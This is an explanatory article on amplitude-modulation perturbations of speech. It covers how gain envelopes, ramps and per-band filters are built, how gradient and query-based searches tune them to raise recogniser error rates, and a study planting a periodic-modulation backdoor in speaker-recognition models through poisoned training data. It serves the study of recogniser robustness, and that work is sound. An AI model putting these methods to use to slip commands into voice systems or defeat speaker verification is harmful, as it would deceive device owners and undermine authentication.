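# Amplitude-modulation perturbations of speech: how they mislead recognisers and when people hear them

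## Speech recognisers, loudness and adversarial changes to audio

An amplitude-modulation perturbation of speech changes how loud a recording is from moment to moment without adding new sound. For example, someone could edit a recording of "turn off the kitchen light" to lower the volume for a few hundredths of a second at the end of "off" and again at the start of "light". A listener would still understand the sentence, though they might notice a flutter. A speech recogniser (a program that turns speech into text) might transcribe it as "turn of the kitchen night".

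Silencing a short slice of a recording can change a speech recogniser's transcript. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, silenced one small slice at a time and compared the transcripts before and after. They then based one version of their attack on the slices that had changed the transcript when silenced.

### Samples, amplitude and decibels

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at even intervals to produce the samples. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second. In the recordings that Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, each sample was a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Amplitude is how far the samples swing from zero. Multiplying every sample in a stretch of speech by a number between zero and one makes it quieter.

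Decibels (dB) express changes in amplitude as ratios. For two amplitudes a and b, the ratio in decibels is 20 log₁₀(a/b), so halving the amplitude gives about −6 dB, cutting it to a tenth gives −20 dB, and cutting it to a hundredth gives −40 dB. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the formula for two energies uses 10 instead of 20 and gives the same result.

A decibel figure compares two quantities, and papers differ over which two. Carlini and Wagner compared the largest sample of the noise they added with the largest sample of the speech. By this measure, the noise averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. They likened this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

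The more usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which takes the whole recording into account. Write x for the original samples and x′ for the altered ones:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( sum of x² / sum of (x′ − x)² )

A high SNR means a small change. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) kept their added noise at an SNR of at least 27 dB, so the speech had at least 500 times the energy of the noise.

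The SNR needs more careful interpretation for changes of gain. Turning a whole recording down by 6 dB halves every sample, and the formula counts the missing half as noise. The SNR is therefore only 6 dB, although a listener hears the same speech slightly quieter. Silencing a few stretches that together hold 1% of the recording's energy gives a higher SNR of 20 dB, although the listener may well miss a consonant.

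### From recording to text

Suppose the kitchen-light recording lasts two seconds, or 32,000 samples, and goes into Whisper, the recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen, 2026) explains its first stages in more detail.

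Whisper first pads the recording with silence to 30 seconds and cuts it into frames, short stretches that it analyses one by one. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds (400 samples), and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so any instant falls into two or three frames. These lengths are a design choice. DeepSpeech is an older recogniser from Mozilla, and the version that Carlini and Wagner attacked used 50 frames a second. "One frame" can therefore mean different amounts of speech in different papers.

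Next, a Fourier transform treats each frame as a mixture of steady tones and calculates the strength of each tone. These strengths form the frame's spectrum. The transform also gives each tone's phase, which is its position in its cycle, but Whisper, like most recognisers of this kind, discards the phase.

Whisper then pools the spectrum into 80 overlapping bands spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows human hearing. Ahadzi and colleagues give the scale as mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The bands are closer together at low frequencies. The lowest 1,000 Hz take up a little over a third of the mel scale between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that 16,000 samples a second can represent.

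Before the neural network processes the audio, the recogniser takes the logarithm of each band's energy to produce log-mel features. A change of gain adds to or subtracts from these values. Whisper sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest value in the recording, raises anything lower to that floor, and then rescales all the values to run from roughly −1 to 1. The network's input is the resulting grid of 80 bands by 3,000 frames, not the audio samples.

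The network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the grid into a sequence of internal descriptions, one for every 20 milliseconds. The decoder then produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the encoder's output and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder a language model conditioned on audio. When a recording is damaged, the rest of the sentence can in principle help the decoder fill a gap, but one wrong word can also lead to errors in the words that follow.

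Other recognisers, such as DeepSpeech, assign probabilities to characters, plus a "blank", at every frame. A fixed rule merges adjacent repeats and then drops the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the frame-by-frame sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

Changes in loudness over time matter to human listeners too. Ahadzi and colleagues cite listening research in which people recognised speech almost perfectly from only the rise and fall of loudness in as few as three frequency bands. Fluctuations at about 4 per second carry the rhythm of syllables, and those at about 15 to 50 per second carry information about individual speech sounds. Because people and recognisers both use these changes, a perturbation of loudness will not necessarily make the recogniser fail before human listeners do.

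### Which systems take which input

Log-mel features remain the usual input to speech recognisers. Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, takes 128 log-mel bands. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 it ranked first among models with downloadable parameters on the English, multilingual and long-recording versions of the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers. *DiCoW* (2025) notes that Whisper moved from 80 bands in its earlier versions to 128 in the later ones. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) reports that the speech encoder of Google's Gemma 4 also works from log-mel features. So does the speech encoder of Meta's SeamlessM4T v2, which *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*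 (2026) reuses.

The main alternative is to give the network the raw waveform, as the wav2vec 2.0 family does. A stack of learned filters turns the samples into one description every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of audio. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project to transcribe more than 1,600 languages, builds on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with 7 billion parameters. Changes in gain reach these networks without passing through a fixed logarithm, so findings about log-mel recognisers may not apply to them. Wu and Rajan point out that developers of commercial services rarely disclose how their systems work.

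### Counting the errors

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They align it with a correct reference transcript, count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divide by the number of words in the reference. If the five-word reference is "Turn off the kitchen light", the transcript "Turn of the kitchen night" has two substitutions, so its WER is 2/5, or 40%. "Turn of the kitchen" also scores 40%, with one substitution and one deletion.

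Word error rate counts inserted words as errors, so it can exceed 100%. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) recorded a rate of 485.7% for one recogniser under heavy added noise.

Word error rate (WER) ignores meaning. Transcribing "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen light" reverses the command but gives a WER of only 20%. WER can also count harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that these could account for up to half the measured WER on some datasets, often because the reference transcripts split contractions from the words around them, so they standardised the text before counting errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for the 86 systems it compares. The relevant measure of an attack is how much it raises a recogniser's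 WER above its WER on the untouched recordings, with the same text rules applied to both.

### What an attacker wants and knows

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. This is close to the definition in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Noise from a passing lorry can also garble a transcript, but it is not an adversarial example because nobody designed it to do so.

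In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the sentence that the recogniser should output, while an untargeted attack only needs to cause a wrong transcript. Carlini and Wagner saw little value in untargeted attacks on audio, since making a recogniser misspell "sentence" hardly helps an adversary. Their argument is fair for a single misspelling but less convincing when most of the words are wrong, which Żelasko and colleagues treat as a distinct threat called denial of service.

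Their scoring separates the two aims by measuring word error rate (WER) against both what the speaker said and what the attacker wanted the recogniser to transcribe. The recogniser Espresso had a WER of 4.4% on clean speech. Under a targeted attack, its WER was 102.6% against the speaker's words and 4.0% against the attacker's, so it transcribed the attacker's sentences about as accurately as it normally transcribed clean speech.

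Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate, for every sample of the recording, whether raising or lowering it would push the output towards error. The calculation runs backwards through both the network and the feature extraction, so using log-mel features doesn't prevent it.

A black-box attacker does not know the recogniser's parameters, but researchers differ on what else the attacker can know or do. Wu and Rajan assume the attacker can still submit recordings and read the transcripts. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, assume the attacker has no information about the system.

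Organisations often train a public model such as Whisper further on their own data and keep the result private, so an attacker may have access to the original model but not the private version. Nafez and colleagues computed noise using the public models, without querying the private versions, and raised the private versions' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6% across four models and three languages. The models included both Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 types, so the weakness is not limited to one kind of input.

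The models are related, which probably explains much of that result. Żelasko and colleagues found that noise lost most of its effect when moved between two unrelated recognisers. Noise computed on Espresso raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2 from 10.9% to 13.7%, while noise computed on DeepSpeech 2 itself, under the same size limit, raised it to 46.4%.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the audio reaches the recogniser. An attacker may be able to supply an altered file directly, or may have to play the sound through a loudspeaker, in which case the room and the microphone change it further. Wu and Rajan assumed that the attacker could supply a file, which is the easier case.

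### Adding noise and changing gain

All the figures in the last few paragraphs come from added noise. The attacker computes a second, quiet signal and adds it to the speech sample by sample. Carlini and Wagner's program searched for the quietest noise that would make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence. Each time it found a solution, it lowered the limit on loudness and searched again, stopping when it found none. The attack worked for all 1,000 pairs of recording and target sentence that they tried.

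Carlini and Wagner measured their adversarial noise in decibels and called it nearly inaudible. A year later, Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, wrote that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. They hid their own noise beneath louder sounds in the speech and checked the result with human listeners. Listening tests are a better measure of whether people notice a perturbation than a figure in decibels.

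Changing the gain multiplies the audio samples by a factor, whereas noise is added to them. For example, adding a little noise to the samples 100, −200 and 50 might give 103, −202 and 54, while halving the gain gives 50, −100 and 25. Noise can therefore put sound into a pause, but a gain change leaves digital silence unchanged because its samples are all zero.

The distinction depends on how fast the gain can change. Multiplying the same three samples by 1.03, 1.01 and 1.08 gives exactly the noisy version. A gain that can change at every sample can reproduce almost any added noise, so it is reasonable to say that gain "adds no new sound" only when it changes slowly compared with the speech waveform.

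(The words "amplitude modulation" also appear in work on ultrasonic voice injection, such as that of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, where they mean carrying speech on an inaudible tone above 20 kHz that the microphone's circuits turn back into speech, a different technique.)

### Who makes such changes

Some people who alter speech in these ways are attackers. Liu and colleagues describe an adversary who wants a voice-controlled device to carry out a malicious command without its owner noticing. Others want to prevent automatic transcription of their own speech, so they aim for a garbled or empty transcript. Carlini and Wagner showed that added noise could make DeepSpeech return an empty transcript for a recording of speech. People protecting their own speech usually have no access to the recogniser's parameters and often do not know which recogniser will process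 the recording.

Researchers make adversarial changes to audio to find out where recognisers fail. Wu and Rajan present their attacks as a way to test security and robustness. Nafez and colleagues used theirs in training, which reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%.

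## How an amplitude-modulation perturbation is built

Let x[n] be the n-th sample of the original recording and g[n] the gain at that moment. The altered recording is

y[n] = g[n] · x[n]

The sequence of gains is called the gain envelope. In the kitchen-light recording, the envelope might fall to 0.2 for about 500 samples at the end of "off" and stay at 1 everywhere else, which leaves the other samples unchanged.

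The formula also works as an addition:

y[n] = x[n] + (g[n] − 1) · x[n]

The second term is the signal an attacker would have to add to the speech to get the same result, so measures designed for added noise apply to gain changes too. With a gain of 0.5, the added signal is the speech itself at half size and upside down. It vanishes wherever the gain is 1 or the speech is silent. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Audio adversarial examples with adaptive filtering*, offer sound samples that make the difference audible: at the end of one recording a conventional attack adds noise, while their multiplicative attack stays silent. (Real pauses usually contain some room noise, which a gain can still turn up or down.)

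### Periodic and stepwise envelopes

A periodic envelope is a sine wave around 1:

g[n] = 1 + m · sin(2πfn/F)

Here f is the number of cycles per second, F is the number of samples per second, and m is the modulation depth, a number between 0 and 1. Below about 10 cycles per second this is the effect that musicians call tremolo, as Smith (2005) notes in *Sinusoidal Modulation of Sinusoids*. The gain swings between 1 + m and 1 − m, so the difference from peak to trough in decibels is

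20 log₁₀((1 + m)/(1 − m))

A modulation depth m of 0.1 gives a peak-to-trough difference of 1.7 dB, 0.3 gives 5.4 dB and 0.5 gives 9.5 dB. The difference grows without limit as m approaches 1, because the trough approaches silence. The peaks and troughs are not equally far from the original level in decibels. At m = 0.5, the peaks are 3.5 dB above it and the troughs 6 dB below it.

Gains above 1 can push a sample past the largest value the audio format can hold. A 16-bit sample of 25,000 multiplied by 1.5 would be 37,500, so the software cuts it off at the maximum of 32,767. This clipping distorts the sound in a way that the envelope formula doesn't describe. The attacker can avoid it by turning the whole recording down first or by using an envelope that never exceeds 1.

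A stepwise envelope divides the recording into frames and gives each frame a single gain. Two seconds of speech in 25-millisecond frames, laid end to end, need 80 gains. In the plainest version, the attacker turns some frames down by the same attenuation depth D, in decibels, and leaves the rest alone. The gain in the altered frames is then

a = 10^(−D/20)

The rule for picking the frames matters a great deal, and a later section deals with it.

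The attacker's frames do not have to line up with the recogniser's. Because Whisper's frames overlap, a 25-millisecond dip affects about five of them but covers at most one completely, so the others contain both attenuated and untouched speech.

### Sidebands, clicks and ramps

Multiplying one sine wave by another produces new frequencies. Smith derives this from the identity

sin A · sin B = [cos(A − B) − cos(A + B)]/2

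If the original sound is a steady 100 Hz tone and the gain rises and falls 20 times a second, the result contains the original tone plus two more, called sidebands, at 80 and 120 Hz. Each sideband has m/2 times the amplitude of the original tone, which is 12 dB below it at m = 0.5 and 26 dB below at m = 0.1. Speech is a mixture of many tones, and each gets its own pair of sidebands.

So a gain change adds frequencies that the recording didn't contain, even though every sample is only a rescaled version of the original. Whether a listener hears them as new sounds depends on their spacing. According to Smith, the ear separates two sidebands only if they are at least a critical bandwidth apart, which is roughly 15 to 20% of their centre frequency. For a component at 1,000 Hz, that means a gap of 150 to 200 Hz, and the gain would have to cycle 75 to 100 times a second to produce it. Sidebands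 much closer together sound like a single beating tone, and those in between sound rough.

Similarly, a recogniser that uses 25-millisecond frames can separate tones only if they are at least roughly 40 Hz apart. A modulation of 4 cycles a second puts sidebands 4 Hz either side of each component, far too close to separate, so the modulation appears in the log-mel features as energy that rises and falls from one frame to the next.

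A sudden jump in gain, by contrast, is a sum of many sine waves, some of them very fast. Each produces its own sidebands, so the energy of the jump spreads widely across the spectrum and a listener may hear a click. When the gain switches between 1 and a, the waveform jumps by (1 − a) times the value of the sample at the switch. The worst case is a deep cut in the middle of a loud vowel, but the jump is much smaller if the waveform is crossing zero at that moment.

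Takahashi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal spectral and temporal envelope representation during the onset phase*, measured this spreading while checking the sounds for an experiment on the hearing of mice. They recorded pure tones that took between 0.01 and 100 milliseconds to reach full volume. Of their three frequencies, only 5,000 Hz is within the range of a recogniser that takes 16,000 samples a second. At 5,000 Hz, tones with rise times of 0.01 to 1 millisecond had extra energy above and below the tone's frequency, and the two shortest rise times also produced a broader spread towards low frequencies. Tones with rise times above 10 milliseconds did not have the extra energy. Because the tones started from silence and were played through one laboratory's loudspeaker, 10 milliseconds is only a rough guide for speech.

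The remedy is a ramp, which moves the gain gradually from 1 to a. Its length and shape both matter. *Auditory-vocal coupling in the naked mole-rat* used squared-cosine ramps because they concentrate the energy near the intended frequency and weaken the unwanted components around it.

 The tone bursts in *Auditory-vocal coupling in the naked mole-rat* lasted only 5 milliseconds, with ramps of 1 millisecond, and their harmonics were still at least 20 dB weaker than the intended tone. For a ramp of R samples from 1 down to a, the squared-cosine shape is

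g[k] = a + (1 − a) · (1 + cos(πk/R))/2, for k from 0 to R

A 10-millisecond ramp at each end of a 25-millisecond frame leaves the gain at its lowest value for only 5 milliseconds. Placing the ramps outside the frame keeps the gain at its lowest value for all 25 milliseconds but also alters the neighbouring speech.

### Separate gains for each frequency band

An attacker can also split each frame into frequency bands and give each band its own gain, which amounts to a time-varying filter. When all the bands in a frame share the same gain, the filter becomes an ordinary gain envelope. The method is therefore closely related to amplitude modulation, but it has many more settings to adjust.

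O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, built an attack this way. They cut four-second recordings into 63 frames of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds) each and set a filter of 128 gains for each frame, for a total of 8,064 numbers in place of about 64,000 separate samples. They applied each filter to its frame's spectrum, turned the result back into sound, and faded each frame out as the next faded in to prevent audible seams.

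They tested the filter on a speaker-verification model, which checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed person, so the results don't show how the method would affect a transcript. They compared it with an additive attack based on Qin and colleagues' masking method. In simulated rooms, the filter made the model accept the wrong speaker in 96.9% of trials, compared with 94.1% for the additive attack. With a real loudspeaker and microphone 3.5 metres apart, both reached 90%.

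Listeners then heard the original and both altered versions, and chose the altered version that sounded more like the original. They chose the filtered version 65.9% of the time, although its change to the waveform was more than three times as large as the other version's by the usual measure (the square root of the summed squares), or about eleven times the energy. The size of a change is a poor guide to how noticeable it is when comparing different kinds of change.

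Setting some gains to zero removes parts of the spectrum. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2023) describes attacks that remove frequency components the recogniser relies on but people don't need in order to understand the speech.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of a gain change

For a stepwise envelope with one attenuation depth, the SNR follows from two numbers. Let E be the energy of the whole recording and p the share of it in the altered frames. In those frames the added signal is (a − 1)x[n], so its energy is (1 − a)² times theirs, or p(1 − a)²E in total. Everywhere else it is zero. Dividing E by this energy and converting to decibels gives

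SNR = −10 log₁₀(p(1 − a)²)

Suppose the altered frames hold a tenth of the energy, so p = 0.1:

| Attenuation depth D | Gain a | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 0.891 | 29.3 dB |
| 3 dB | 0.708 | 20.7 dB |
| 6 dB | 0.501 | 16.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 0.100 | 10.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 0.010 | 10.1 dB |
| Full silence | 0 | 10.0 dB |

Increasing the attenuation from 1 to 6 dB lowers the SNR by more than 13 dB, but going from 20 dB to complete silence lowers it by less than 1 dB. At 20 dB, nine-tenths of the amplitude has already gone, so removing the rest barely increases the difference from the original. Removing that last tenth is still a very large change on a logarithmic scale, which is why log-mel features can keep changing after the SNR has almost stopped falling.

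Added noise has no such limit, since an attacker can always make it louder. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tested additive attacks on programs that clean up noisy speech. Loosening the constraint on the noise lowered the SNR from 32.5 dB to 7.7 dB.

The formula also gives the same SNR for doubling a vowel and deleting it, because a gain of 2 and a gain of 0 both produce an added signal as large as the speech. Since p is a share of energy, not of time, silencing a tenth of the recording lowers the SNR very little if that tenth consists of faint consonants.

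For a periodic envelope, the squared added gain averages m²/2, provided the loudness of the speech doesn't rise and fall in step with the envelope. The SNR is then about 23 dB at m = 0.1 and 9 dB at m = 0.5.

The peak comparison that Carlini and Wagner used, and that *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) also reports, is even less informative for gain changes. Silencing only the loudest moment gives 0 dB, the same as silencing the entire recording.

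### Searching for an envelope

In general, the attacker seeks the envelope g that causes the most recognition error within set limits, which might cover the lowest and highest gain, the number of altered frames, the steepness of the ramps, or the SNR. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) instead states the problem as finding the smallest change that makes the model err.

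For amplitude modulation, it makes more sense to limit the gains than to use a limit designed for added noise. Żelasko and colleagues describe attacks in which no sample may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Under that rule, a gain envelope could silence any passage whose samples all lie below ε in magnitude but could barely change a loud vowel. With ε = 100, a sample of 10,000 could change by only 1%.

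A gradient search is a white-box method, though the parameters may come from a similar model that stands in for the target. It also needs a substitute for word error rate, because a count of whole words doesn't change when a gain moves by a tiny amount. Attackers use the model's loss instead, a number that grows smoothly as the model gives less probability to the correct transcript. The search then goes roughly as follows for a stepwise envelope:

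1. Run the altered recording through the model and calculate the loss L.
2. Work backwards to find how L would change with each sample y[n].
3. For each frame, multiply each of those values by the original sample x[n] and add up the products. The sum is the effect of that frame's gain on the loss.
4. Move each gain a little in the direction that raises the loss, then push any gain that has broken a limit back to the nearest permitted value.
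5. Repeat.

Step 3 follows from the chain rule of calculus. The fast gradient sign method stops after one round, while projected gradient descent repeats the process. Żelasko and colleagues note that repetition makes the attack stronger but slower.

Attackers usually also want the change to be hard to hear. O'Reilly and colleagues alternated between the two goals, adjusting the sound to fool the model while the attack was failing and to be more like the original once it succeeded, so they didn't have to choose how much weight to give each goal. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) used a fixed weight on audibility in an additive attack. Raising the weight made the noise less noticeable, but the number of rounds grew exponentially, and the attack never became imperceptible.

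The search causes most of the transcription errors, at least in one related method. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters features of the speech and then rebuilds the sound from them. Without the part of the objective that rewards transcription errors, the rebuilt speech had a WER of 6.6%, close to that of untouched speech. With the full objective, the WER was 78.2%, even after a loudspeaker had played the audio and a smartphone had re-recorded it.

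A query-based search suits a black-box attacker because it needs only the recogniser's responses to altered recordings. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm for this search. Such an algorithm makes many candidate recordings, keeps those that score best, combines and varies them, and repeats the process. The attacker can score each candidate by how far the recogniser's transcript is from the correct one, or by how close it is to a transcript the attacker has chosen.

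Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) combined a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients in *SMACK*, using only the transcripts returned by the recognisers they attacked. The attack succeeded in 84.9% of cases on average across five systems. It changed the rhythm and intonation of the speech with a generative model, so it shows what a query-based search can achieve without added noise, but it is weak evidence about changes in gain alone.

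Whether such a search is practical depends largely on the number of unknowns. A periodic envelope has three: depth, rate and starting point. Trying every combination of ten values for each takes 1,000 queries. An envelope that either silences or keeps each of 80 frames has 2⁸⁰ possible forms, or about 10²⁴. Testing the frames one at a time takes only 80 queries, but it misses frames that matter only in combination.

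A third possibility is to train a neural network in advance, since live speech doesn't allow a separate search for every recording. *VoiceBlock* presents a network that applies a time-varying filter to a person's speech as they talk, with the aim of misleading speaker recognition.

### Periodic modulation as a trigger learned in training

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, used a periodic envelope for a different kind of attack, planting a backdoor in speaker-recognition models, which identify who is talking. The attacker applies the envelope to a small part of the training data and labels those recordings as a chosen speaker. A model trained on this data still identifies the speaker correctly in ordinary recordings, but names the chosen speaker when a recording has the envelope.

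A backdoor trigger only has to be a pattern that the model can learn to detect, and the false labels teach the model how to classify it. But an envelope that fools a normally trained recogniser has to damage or disguise the speech information that the recogniser already uses. The study's success rates therefore don't show how often the same envelope would make a normally trained model err. They also concern speakers' identities, not words.

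The envelope was

A(t) = a_center + a_range · sin(2πnt/T)

where T is the length of the recording and n the number of cycles in it. Cai and colleagues used three cycles and let the gain run from 0.3 to 2.0. That corresponds to a centre of 1.15 and a range of 0.85 either side. Because the three cycles stretch to fit the recording, the rate depends on its length: half a cycle per second for a six-second recording.

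The gain changes by 16.5 dB from trough to peak, although the paper describes the variations as minor. The SNR formula gives only about 4 dB for the altered speech. The slowness of the change presumably makes it less obtrusive, since speakers' voices also rise and fall in volume over a few seconds.

They altered 5% of the training data and tested four models on two collections of speech, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. The d-vector and x-vector models are older designs, while RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN are more recent. The models assigned between 94.8% and 98.0% of the modulated recordings to the chosen speaker. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by less than 1 percentage point in seven of the eight combinations and by 1.8 points in the other, ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech. (The paper's text puts the success rates above 95% and the losses within 1.5 points, which its own table doesn't quite support.)

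A trigger that changed the speed of the speech succeeded about as often, at 93.8% to 98.3%, so changing loudness seems to have no special advantage. Cai and colleagues also tested what they call frequency modulation, with success rates of 97.1% to 99.2%. They describe it as multiplying the waveform by a sine wave that sweeps between 1 and 4 cycles per second. Taken literally, that is another gain envelope, one that repeatedly passes through zero.

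Thirty volunteers judged whether five altered recordings from each attack sounded natural. They accepted 96.6% of the amplitude-modulated recordings, 90.6% of the frequency-modulated ones and all of the clean ones. An automatic quality model scored 452 of 500 amplitude-modulated recordings above 3, compared with 483 clean ones. These results are encouraging for an attacker, but it is easier to make a recording sound natural than to make it indistinguishable from the original. A listener who has never heard the original may mistake a slow swell in volume for the speaker's own delivery.

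The study's most useful test of modulation depth, run on LibriSpeech, kept the lowest gain at 0.3 and varied the highest. The percentages are Cai and colleagues' success rates, and the decibel figures are calculated from the gains.

| Gain range | Trough to peak | d-vector | x-vector | RawNet3 | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.0 | 10.5 dB | 85.7% | 83.2% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 to 1.3 | 12.7 dB | 87.6% | 86.6% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
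| 0.3 to 1.7 | 15.1 dB | 92.1% | 90.9% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.3 to 2.0 | 16.5 dB | 95.9% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| 0.3 to 2.3 | 17.7 dB | 96.8% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Deeper modulation made the trigger more reliable in all four models. But even the mildest setting varied the gain by more than 10 dB, so the test doesn't show whether a model could learn a swing of 1 or 2 dB. Raising the highest gain also raised the average gain from 0.65 to 1.3, which may account for some of the improvement. The number of cycles was three in every test. The volunteers rated only one setting, so their ratings don't show how naturalness changes with modulation depth.

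The trigger still worked fairly well in harder conditions. When a computer speaker played the recordings in an ordinary room, the average success rate was 81%. It was 76% when the attacker altered only recordings that came from the chosen speaker, which left no false labels to detect. However, the attacker had to alter 9% of the data to do this. Further training on clean recordings weakened the backdoor, but the success rate stayed above 55%.

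## What attenuation depth does to a recogniser

Suppose an attacker multiplies every sample in one frame by the same gain a. Each tone in the frame's spectrum then has a times its old amplitude and a² times its old energy. A mel band is a weighted sum of those energies, so a band with energy E ends up with a²E, and its logarithm becomes

log₁₀(a²E) = log₁₀ E + 2 log₁₀ a = log₁₀ E − D/10

where D is the attenuation depth in decibels. The same D/10 comes off every band. In a vowel, the peaks and valleys that separate "ah" from "ee" keep their heights relative to one another, and the whole pattern slides down. A recogniser that judged each frame by its spectral shape alone would give the same answer as before.

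Attenuating a frame changes its contrast with the neighbouring frames, which also carries information. Consonants such as "b", "g" and "t" usually begin with a brief near-silence followed by a burst of sound, so a deep dip inside a vowel resembles the start of one of these consonants.

### The shift on Whisper's scale

A copy of Whisper's code on Hugging Face lets us quantify the shift. The code takes base-10 logarithms of energy, so one unit is 10 dB and Whisper's 80 dB floor lies 8 units below the highest value. The code applies the floor, then adds 4 to every value and divides the result by 4. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for Whisper, gives the same steps.

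An attenuation of D dB lowers the logarithm by D/10 and the final feature by D/40. The feature therefore falls by 0.15 for 6 dB, 0.5 for 20 dB and 1 for 40 dB. Feature values within a recording can differ by at most 2.

The floor limits the shift for faint sounds. If a recording's loudest value is 1, its floor is −1. A band 10 dB below the loudest value starts at 0.75, and a 20 dB cut moves it to 0.25. A band 70 dB below the loudest value starts at −0.75. The same cut would move it to −1.25, but the floor stops it at −1. In general, a cut of D dB moves a band that starts L dB below the maximum by D/40 or (80 − L)/40, whichever is smaller.

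The spectral shape survives a moderate cut but gradually disappears as the cut gets very deep. The valleys between the peaks reach the floor first, then the peaks, until all 80 bands have the same value. A frame whose strongest band is 10 dB below the recording's maximum becomes completely flat at 70 dB of attenuation. Cutting it further, even to digital silence, doesn't change Whisper's input.

A 16-bit file may lose the sound at a shallower depth than that. At 40 dB of attenuation the gain is 0.01, so a sample of 40 becomes 0.4, which rounds to zero when the attacker saves the file. A faint consonant made up of samples this small becomes digital silence, although the formula still predicts some sound at that depth.

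If the attacker turns down the loudest moment of the recording so that the highest value falls by 3 dB, the floor also falls by 3 dB, and every feature that was at the floor can drop by up to 0.075. These include the features of the silence that Whisper adds to fill its 30-second input. A change to one frame can therefore alter frames many seconds away, though only in their faintest features.

### Why turning everything down is different

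Turning down the whole recording by D dB lowers every feature and the floor by D/40, so no frame changes relative to any other. Whisper doesn't remove this shift, because the 4 it adds is the same for every recording. After a 20 dB cut, features that ran from −1 to 1 run from −1.5 to 0.5. The network has to handle these lower values, and presumably it can because its training data included plenty of quiet recordings.

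Other recognisers remove the shift by subtracting each band's average over the recording. If every frame falls by D, the average falls by D too, so the subtraction cancels the change, apart from rounding and the effect of any floor.

Normalisation does not cancel a local dip. If the attacker turns down a share q of the frames by D, the average falls by only qD. Subtracting it leaves those frames (1 − q)D lower than before and all the others qD higher. With 5% of the frames cut by 20 dB, the altered frames end up 19 dB lower and the rest 1 dB higher.

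*Moonshine* (2024), which introduces a recogniser for live transcription and voice commands, tested the effect of changing the gain of whole recordings. Moonshine Base had a lower word error rate than the Whisper model in the comparison over most of the range, but a higher one below a gain of −40 dB. Recognisers can evidently tolerate heavy uniform attenuation, but this is weak evidence of how they handle a 20 dB dip in the middle of a word, which also changes the contrast between frames.

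### How overlapping frames blur a short dip

Because Whisper's frames overlap, most of them contain only part of a short dip. Before the Fourier transform, Whisper multiplies each frame by a Hann window, a smooth curve that gives full weight to the middle of the frame and almost none to the ends. The effect of a dip on a frame therefore depends as much on where it falls in the frame as on how long it lasts.

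The table shows how far the total energy of different frames falls during a 25-millisecond dip with abrupt edges, calculated for a sound of steady loudness.

| Attenuation depth | Frame exactly under the dip | Frames 10 ms earlier and later | Deepest frames if the dip is 5 ms out of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 6.0 dB | 3.6 dB | 5.8 dB |
| 10 dB | 10.0 dB | 4.9 dB | 9.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 20.0 dB | 5.9 dB | 16.3 dB |
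| 40 dB | 40.0 dB | 6.0 dB | 18.6 dB |
| Silence | down to the floor | 6.0 dB | 18.6 dB |

In the last column, the dip starts halfway between the starts of two frames. No frame lies entirely inside it, and the untouched speech at the frame's edge limits how far the frame's level can fall. Complete silence then lowers the most affected frames by less than 19 dB, or about 0.47 on Whisper's scale, only 2.3 dB more than a 20 dB dip does. An attacker who edits the file can line the dip up with the frames, but someone who doesn't know where the recogniser's frames begin can't rely on doing so. A dip of at least 35 milliseconds covers one whole frame wherever it starts.

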